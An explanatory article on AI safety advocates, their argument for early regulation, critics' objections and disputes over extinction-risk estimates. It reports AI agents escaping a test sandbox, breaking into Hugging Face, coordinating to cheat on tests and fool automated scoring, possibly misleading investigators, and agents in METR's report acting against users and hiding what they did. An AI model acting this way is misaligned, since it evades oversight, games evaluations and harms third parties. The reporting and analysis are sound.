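# How policymakers and commentators respond to AI safety advocates and their arguments

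## Who AI safety advocates are and what they ask governments to do

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to act against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The dangers that concern them range from large cyberattacks and engineered pandemics to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some advocates work at the companies that build the most capable systems, but most campaign groups are separate from those companies. Advocates first reached a wide public in 2023 with two open letters. They moved to the centre of American politics in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers.

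Some politicians, officials, journalists, scholars and industry figures dispute the advocates' argument or proposed remedy. Others object to the advocates' motives, funding, associations or culture.

### The argument for acting early

Advocates differ in their wording, but most versions of the argument run through five steps.

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities in most fields, and perhaps soon. The hurry comes from what researchers call recursive self-improvement: AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so progress speeds up. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that the leading firms think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's power to understand or control the results.

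2. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend, or check which goals it has. This is the problem of alignment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a statement on the Paris AI summit that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after training that looks innocuous. One Google DeepMind researcher put the gap this way: testers can find out whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will go on behaving well when it matters.

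3. Competition shortens testing. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and so does a country. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), borrowed the name of a standard problem in game theory, in which each party's best move for itself leaves everyone worse off.

4. The damage could be irreversible. Societies usually learn safety from accidents, but a system able to hide its tracks, copy itself and gather resources might not leave anyone in a position to learn. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the 2026 break-in, wrote afterwards that she was unsure there would be another warning shot "before it's too late", as Mother Jones reported in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

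5. Governments should therefore act before the dangerous systems exist. Companies cannot leave the race one by one, and lawmaking is slow. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.

These steps don't depend on today's systems being able to cause extinction, or on catastrophe being more likely than not. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says current models pose no such threat. But he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The figure is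 his personal judgement, and other advocates give much higher estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says experts are split between those who put the chance at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent, and that a bridge whose safety was disputed in this way would be closed at once.

Advocates also disagree about what determines the size of the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that careful developers can make the risks very small, so the odds are not fixed. Soares doubts that security measures or oversight would help once self-improvement begins in earnest. Much of the dispute over policy follows from this disagreement, because requiring companies to take care is enough only if care can make the technology safe, and otherwise the law has to stop them from building it.

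### Research groups, campaigners, funders and company staff

Research nonprofits supply much of the evidence. METR tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and whether they could mount cyberattacks or resist shutdown. Its May 2026 report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, works more on theory and has become one of the strictest advocates of halting AI development.

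Campaign groups try to persuade the public and legislators. The Future of Life Institute organises open letters. PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, holds protests for a worldwide pause, and ControlAI lobbies lawmakers. A few large donors fund many of the nonprofits. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds AI safety work and helped to found the Future of Life Institute.

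The remaining advocates are or were employees of AI companies. Amodei and Hubinger work at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, publicly criticised its safety standards and now leads a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. People often move between these groups, and projects often involve more than one of them. For example, METR has run pilot assessments with the companies it studies, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped company employees organise *Pacing the Frontier*.

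### The movements around them

Critics and supporters both describe AI safety advocates by reference to four currents of thought. One is effective altruism (EA), a loose movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. An AFP explainer in The Standard of Hong Kong traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for distant strangers. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes became global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophes.

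Longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, developed within EA. It gives special importance to extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing. The rationalist community, a related movement online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, formed around the writing of Yudkowsky, whose warnings that a superintelligence might kill everyone go back to the 2000s. Many people belong to both the rationalist community and EA, and EA has been a major source of staff and money for AI safety work, which has made it a target for opponents in Washington. But people can accept the argument without belonging to either movement. Amodei says he is not part of EA, and none of the argument's five steps depends on the interests of people not yet born.

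AI ethics is a different tradition of research and advocacy that focuses on present harms, fairness and corporate power. A typical work, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. People in this tradition also want governments to regulate AI, but many of them distrust talk of extinction.

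### From the 2023 letters to the end of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of people signed, including more than a hundred professors of AI, Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not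 call for any particular law, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

The warnings gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the company was testing two models on a set of hacking problems when they found a way out of their closed environment to the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

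OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, whose report appeared in August. According to Mother Jones, they found that around 1,200 agents had cooperated to cheat on the tests, and that the attack was part of an effort to learn how to fool the automated scoring. Their account is the fullest from outside the company, but it has gaps. The agents had been hacking through systems for two months, but OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also relied on one of the models involved to read the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

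*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter carried weight because of the seniority of its signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Amodei and several of his co-founders. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped to shape the wording. An early version had 1,171 signatures and the total later reached 1,324, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison's count. Signatories were a small part of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces figures, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that put them at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's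 staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 100 million views. Private fears are hard to verify, but Hubinger agreed publicly, as did Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, whose reply appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but expected the pressure to race to force companies to cut corners.

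The following weekend Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally badly aligned group might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would delay going public until 2027 over safety concerns. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* that President Donald Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". By November, when Amodei published his second essay, Washington had set up an incident hotline with China, the White House had issued a voluntary accord with the companies, and bills were before Congress.

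### From disclosure to prohibition

Disclosure is the mildest demand. In an earlier appeal, current and former staff said that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In January 2026, Amodei still described transparency legislation as the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). California and New York already require the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. In June, his company, Anthropic, went further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for regular reports on a developer's overall risk and a published review of those reports by at least one qualified outside evaluator.

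Other advocates want outside experts to have access to AI companies' models and work. After the break-in, METR asked that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and that they be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The first step in Amodei's September plan was to embed evaluators, outside experts with the same continuing access as employees, an idea based on the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, OpenAI promised to match it, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other AI companies.

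Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get official permission before training or releasing a powerful system. After the break-in, Kokotajlo complained that a corner shop must meet more safety rules to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI must to run thousands of agents, and he listed licensing among the missing controls. Anthropic has asked for a narrower power that would let governments intervene in the deployment of systems that pose significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

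Advocates also ask governments to limit development itself. In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. In ten months, he had moved from asking for information to be published to asking for limits on speed. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than any federal law, and companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness.

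A pause can take several forms. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a scheme in which developers stop when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only when it meets safety thresholds. In the loosest version, only public pressure makes developers comply. In stricter versions, they agree among themselves to pause, or share a single auditor whose findings bind them all. In the strictest, the law requires them to run the tests and to stop if a model fails. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's later open letter, which had over 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

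These limits would bind only the countries that adopt them, so many advocates also want an international agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts propose a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side can verify the other's restraint. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants talks with China, but alongside limits on China's access to advanced chips, so that the United States does not lose its lead in a slowdown.

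Even the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about what they want built. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government does. Soares, by contrast, attacked the letter as "softpedaling" because it mentioned realising AI's potential but not extinction. Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Soares's alarm, defended the omission on the grounds that a blunter letter would have drawn fewer and less senior signatories.

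The sharpest disagreement is over whether to pause AI development. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He now sees great value in an extra year or two, but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied in December 2026, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join. He asked whether Amodei would want a pause that bound everyone, and said the essay does not explain why Anthropic believes it can build AI safely. He also reported that the companies, to protect their intellectual property, had not given the embedded evaluators the full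 employee-like access they had promised.

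## Objections to an argument and objections to the people who make it

An objection to an argument disputes a premise, an inference or a proposed remedy. People who say that AI progress will stall, or that a pause would hand the lead to China, are objecting to the argument. An objection to the people who make the argument questions their motives, funding, associations or character, as in "They're trying to sell their product" or "billionaires pay their salaries". A single remark can do both. When Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", he denied the danger and implied that the people who warn of it are dishonest.

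Objections to an argument need different evidence from objections to the person making it. Bank records can show who pays a campaigner, but evidence about whether developers could control a system far beyond human ability has to come from elsewhere, such as laboratory tests.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. Fear of superintelligent AI spread partly through the online community around Yudkowsky, which may help explain why some people have it, but that history doesn't show whether the fear is justified. C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for the related habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and going straight to explaining why they believe what they do.

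### Kinds of personal attack

An *ad hominem* argument is an argument against a person. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, notes that introductory logic books usually treat it as a fallacy, but he disagrees. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, hold that some personal attacks are reasonable, depending on the kind of attack and the purpose of the discussion. They describe five main kinds, all of which can be used in arguments about AI.

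- In a direct attack, the critic says that the speaker has a bad character, and in particular that he is dishonest.
- In a bias attack, the critic says that the speaker has something to gain or is following a party line. An AI company that asks for regulation invites this reply if the rules would burden its smaller rivals.
- Poisoning the well is an extreme bias attack. The critic says that the speaker is so dogmatic or dishonest that nothing he says can count. An example would be the claim that nobody linked to effective altruism could ever judge AI fairly.
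- In a circumstantial attack, the critic points to a conflict between the speaker's words and his actions or affiliations. "If you think it could kill everyone, why are you building it?" is a circumstantial attack.
- In a situational attack, the critic says that the speaker's position in life disqualifies him. Krabbe and Walton imagine a retired Dutch general who wants to send ground troops to the Gulf, and whose grandson retorts that he won't have to go. A healthy researcher who would accept slower medical progress for the sake of safety could get the same answer.

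Critics who use the bias attack say that a speaker's views fit his interests too neatly. The circumstantial attack is nearly the opposite, an objection that his views don't fit his conduct. Critics can therefore attack a person with a stake in a subject whatever he says about it.

According to Krabbe and Walton, a fair personal attack shifts the burden of proof to the person attacked, who must then have a chance to meet it. They reject poisoning the well and situational attacks in any discussion that aims to resolve a disagreement, because both tend to end the discussion. In courts and elections, which serve other purposes, people may legitimately question a witness's honesty or a candidate's integrity, within limits.

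Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, tests such an attack by asking whether evidence supports the allegation, whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that the speaker deserves less trust or that his claim is false. In Walton's example, a parent tells her child not to smoke, and the child replies that the parent smokes. The child has a reason to doubt her sincerity but no reason to think smoking is harmless, and she could still show him pictures of diseased lungs. An engineer who calls advanced AI dangerous but keeps building it is in much the same position as the parent.

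### When a warning rests on someone's word

Whether an objection to the source is relevant usually depends on the answer to Walton's question about credibility. The speaker's motives are part of the evidence if the audience has to take his word, but they don't matter if the audience can check the premises and follow the reasoning, because a valid proof is still valid when a liar presents it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views about when a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says. Reductionists say that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists say that he may believe the speaker unless he has a reason not to. On both views, the hearer isn't justified if he has an unanswered reason to think the testimony false or unreliable. A financial interest can give him such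 a reason, so a speaker's motives can be relevant whichever view is right.

The advocates' claims differ in how much they depend on trusting the speaker. Anyone can follow the reasoning that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to its rivals. The July 2026 break-in can be partly checked because there was an outside investigation. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, and Coxon's account of his colleagues' private fears, depend much more on the speaker's word. Coxon's motives are therefore relevant to whether his account should be believed, but questioning an advocate's motives doesn't address the argument about competition.

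Besides asking about a speaker's motives, listeners can ask whether he is in a position to know what he claims. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople should choose between rival experts whose subject they don't understand, and compares these laypeople to jurors who hear conflicting eyewitnesses. Jurors who didn't see the crime can still find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. In another of Goldman's examples, a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic, then opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be sincere, but the man now has little reason to rely on his description.

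In AI, this test often favours insiders. Employees can see models that the public can't, while most campaigners and academics have to rely on what companies publish. But employees' salaries, and often their shares, depend on those companies, so the people with the best access to the technology tend to have the largest financial interest in it. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to give access to people without that interest.

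*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) is more hopeful about ordinary citizens, arguing that they can judge which experts are trustworthy and whether experts agree without assessing the science themselves. Its main example is global warming. The method helps less with extinction from AI, where well-qualified people disagree widely. Some philosophers also doubt that laypeople can apply such tests reliably without expertise of their own.

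### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motive should count. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use it in *Argument Content and Argument Source* to combine the strength of a message with the reliability of its source. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate the danger of AI or anyone's honesty.

Suppose a listener gives a danger a 0.3 chance of being real before anyone speaks (his prior). A disinterested expert would warn him with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The chance that the danger is real and the expert warns is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that it is not real and the expert warns is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After a warning, the listener should therefore put the chance that the danger is real at 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77.

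The table repeats the calculation for a speaker who profits from warning and for one who loses from it. The last column gives the listener's belief if the speaker could have warned but stayed silent.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
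| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

How far a warning should move the listener depends on the ratio between the speaker's chance of warning when the danger is real and his chance of warning when it isn't. That ratio is eight for the disinterested speaker, one and a half for the speaker who profits from warning, and 25 for the speaker who loses by it. A critic who shows that a supposedly disinterested speaker stands to profit has therefore given the listener a good reason to lower his belief from 0.77 to 0.39, but not below his prior of 0.3. Even if the speaker would have warned just as readily with no danger, the ratio would be one and the listener would return to that prior. To push belief lower, the critic would have to show that the speaker is more likely to warn when the danger is unreal, as a habitual liar might be.

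A listener who discounts a speaker moves back towards his own prior, but this does not refute the claim. If the claim is about a catastrophe, a prior of 0.3 would still be a strong reason for precautions. A listener who started at 0.01 would reach only about 0.07 after a warning from the disinterested expert. People who react differently to the same speaker may therefore agree about his honesty but disagree about the danger.

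A campaigner who is paid to warn about AI may believe every word he says. But if he would have issued the same warning whatever the latest evidence showed, the warning itself is weak evidence, though the evidence he cites may still be strong. When a speaker stands to lose by warning, his silence lowers belief only to 0.18, so the public should take limited comfort from the silence of staff whose confidentiality agreements discourage them from speaking.

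Hahn and colleagues show that a report from a partly reliable source can raise belief only so far, however strong the evidence in it, because the source may have got it wrong. To test whether people reason roughly this way, they ran an experiment in which 97 British sixth-form students judged how convincing they found arguments for various claims, such as that a product was safe. In the version about a new drug, the speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students gave weight to both the evidence and the source, and strong evidence counted for more when the source was good. A company's account of its own safety tests has the same weakness as the email, though to a lesser degree, and independent replication is the obvious remedy.

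### An executive, a fellow and an industry critic

An executive who warns about his own product is hard to place in the table. Krabbe and Walton discuss a similar case, in which a woman on the board of a coal company joins a debate about acid rain. If she says the problem is exaggerated, critics call her biased. If she says it is serious, they ask why she is helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. They would allow both criticisms but let her reply, for example by citing an independent study or explaining what the board is doing about pollution.

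Amodei faces the second criticism when people ask why Anthropic builds the technology he fears. He can answer with his reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development. Those reasons are claims about the world, so a critic who disputes them is now objecting to his argument rather than to him.

The bias charge is harder to settle, because an executive could gain or lose by giving a warning. It might advertise the power of his product or lead to rules that hurt his competitors, but it might also frighten customers and bring rules that cost his own company money. In the example, that is the difference between 0.39 and 0.91, so evidence about what the companies gain matters a great deal to anyone relying on an executive's word. A company's admission that its own agents broke into another firm is more credible than talk of distant dangers, because the admission can bring lawsuits and investigations,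 while such talk carries little risk for the company.

Suppose a donor who wants strict AI laws pays the salary of a fellow, a temporary policy adviser, in a legislator's office. The legislator can check the fellow's memos against their sources and ask a lawyer to read his draft bill. But he may also choose which experts to invite and which options to leave out, and she can't check what he omits. She therefore relies on his judgement more than a newspaper reader relies on a columnist's. Even if the donor gives no instructions but picks only people who already share his fears, a sincere fellow may give the same advice whatever the evidence. Disclosing who pays the fellow would let the legislator ask for a second opinion, but it wouldn't show that his bill is bad.

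The same standard applies when advocates dismiss critics as industry-funded. If an economist with industry funding publishes an estimate of what a licensing law would cost, other economists can check the data and assumptions. If an engineer says that his employer's unreleased models are under control, outsiders mostly have to trust him, so his salary is relevant. An advocate who dismisses both because of their funding makes the mistake he complains about when opponents attack his donors.

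Some sources deserve to be ignored. The philosopher Patrick Bondy says he would be justified in ignoring a known con man's financial advice. But ignoring a con man's praise of a share gives an investor no reason to think its price will fall. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* raises the more common difficulty that all the available experts may have biases or interests. If a reassurance and a warning both come from interested speakers, are independent and carry equal weight, they cancel out and the listener returns to his starting estimate of 0.3. He then needs evidence that doesn't depend on either speaker's word.

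### When the objection bears on the remedy

Most of the remedies that advocates propose would give somebody new authority, so governments also have to decide whom to trust with it. Licensing would let officials veto powerful models, and the shared auditor in one version of *Coordinated Pausing* could halt several companies at once. The character, funding and connections of the people in these posts are therefore relevant to judging the policy, just as a candidate's integrity is relevant to deciding whether to elect him.

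Suppose a critic shows that most of the likely auditors have worked for the companies they would inspect, or depend on the same few donors. This is an objection to the source, but it is also a sound objection to the remedy as proposed, even if the danger is real. A real danger would make the objection more serious, because the auditors' mistakes or favouritism would do more harm.

The objection supports choosing different auditors, setting stricter rules on conflicts of interest, or creating a way to appeal their decisions. It supports having no auditor only if nobody acceptable could do the job or if the role would do more harm than good. Without an auditor, the company's executives still decide whether to release a dangerous model, and their motives are open to the same questions.

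## Is the danger real? Disputes over the evidence

In October 2016 a White House committee published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an early attempt by the US government to decide how seriously to take fears of superintelligence. The committee accepted the prevailing view among industry experts that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It thought long-term fears should have little effect on current policy, because a government that believed them would do almost the same things for now as one that didn't. Either would deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused and pay for research on what might come later.

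Both parts of this reasoning are now in doubt. Many researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner, and advocates want pauses and limits on the speed of AI development, which would be hard to justify if there were no danger. Whether the danger is real therefore matters to policy in a way it didn't in 2016.

### Scenarios that nobody has seen

Critics often object that the advocates are describing science fiction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking", according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic did much to spread the warnings, admitted that he found it hard to convey specific scenarios.

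Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined such scenarios one at a time. According to CityNews, they concluded that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because military command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if armed forces included AI in the decision-making process, or if an AI got into the systems without permission. They also thought AI could transform the design of pathogens, but in their scenario people still planned and carried out the attack.

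*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes caused by accidents or misuse and those in which an AI pursues its own goals against human interests. RAND's work gives more support to fears of misuse. The fear of AI acting alone is more prominent in the academic literature and harder to illustrate.

Yudkowsky and others reply with an analogy from chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to say which moves will beat him, so the lack of a detailed scenario is not reassuring. The analogy explains why an advocate might be unable to give details, but it assumes that the AI is much more capable than we are and is working against us, and sceptics doubt both.

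### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. Insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from known physics, but no comparable theory links AI research to extinction. The third way is personal judgement, but a good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that someone can judge an event unlike any before it.

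The figures in circulation give this objection some force, because they measure different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 per cent but gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

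*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio). Some are estimates of the chance of extinction, and others of a permanent loss of human power. The paper still defends using such estimates to set priorities, on the grounds that many knowledgeable people, including some who built the technology, think the chance of catastrophe is substantial.

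The objection also applies to low estimates. If nobody can estimate the risk, LeCun's figure is no more trustworthy than Yampolskiy's, and a government can't use it to treat the danger as negligible. The estimates do show that well-informed people have failed to rule out a catastrophe. That may be enough to justify research, but a legislator can't tell from it whether the chance is one in three or one in ten thousand.

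### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Individual estimates mostly come from people who have chosen to share them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tries to reach a wider set of researchers with a survey it has run four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the main question about catastrophe, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts pooled three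 versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question from the 2023 round, which asked how likely it was that advances in AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, and it sets no deadline. Reporting the result as a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone is therefore wrong, and adding "within a decade" makes the error worse.

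In 2023 the median answer to that question was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The median doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to choose round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

The low response rate is the most obvious weakness. The respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance make up about 4 per cent of the addresses that received an invitation, so the result describes AI researchers in general only if those who didn't reply think much like those who did. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 round, looked for this kind of bias and report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences between groups less likely, but it doesn't show whether worried people were more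 likely to reply than unworried people in the same group.

A survey at a Harvard event on existential risk shows how large such an effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the question before the event began, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who go to a talk on extinction are not typical of AI researchers. AI Impacts avoided the worst of this problem by choosing its sample from publication records.

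AI Impacts thinks the sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues. For some purposes that is an advantage. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to promote a product can't explain their answers.

Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The researchers aren't sure why the two dates are so far apart. AI researchers' answers about extinction deserve at least as much caution as these.

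The survey helps advocates less on policy than they might like. Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. But respondents were split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 per cent choosing faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. More saw cause for serious concern in false information (83 per cent) than in powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can consistently give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and worry more about problems he sees every day.

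### Slow adoption and missing breakthroughs

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a second, more far-reaching objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing a method, developing useful products from it and adopting those products as separate processes. Capabilities can improve quickly in a laboratory while hospitals, banks and factories take decades to change how they work. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before electric motors brought most of their benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI.

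They argue that slow adoption would also give people time to find faults, because an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to policies that try to stop a superintelligence from being built.

The argument is strong when the harm depends on widespread use, but weaker when the harm could begin at the developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and no customer had to adopt them first. Automated AI research would likewise need only a few companies to adopt it, and those companies are the keenest users of their own products. They would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments, so this reply doesn't show that progress would be explosive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make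 mathematicians obsolete?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. But the paper adds that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

LeCun expects more time for a different reason. He has argued for years that large language models, which learn mainly from text, do not properly understand the physical world and cannot plan in it, and that more computing power will not change this. If he is right, the industry is not close to building the systems that advocates fear, even if its current products are impressive.

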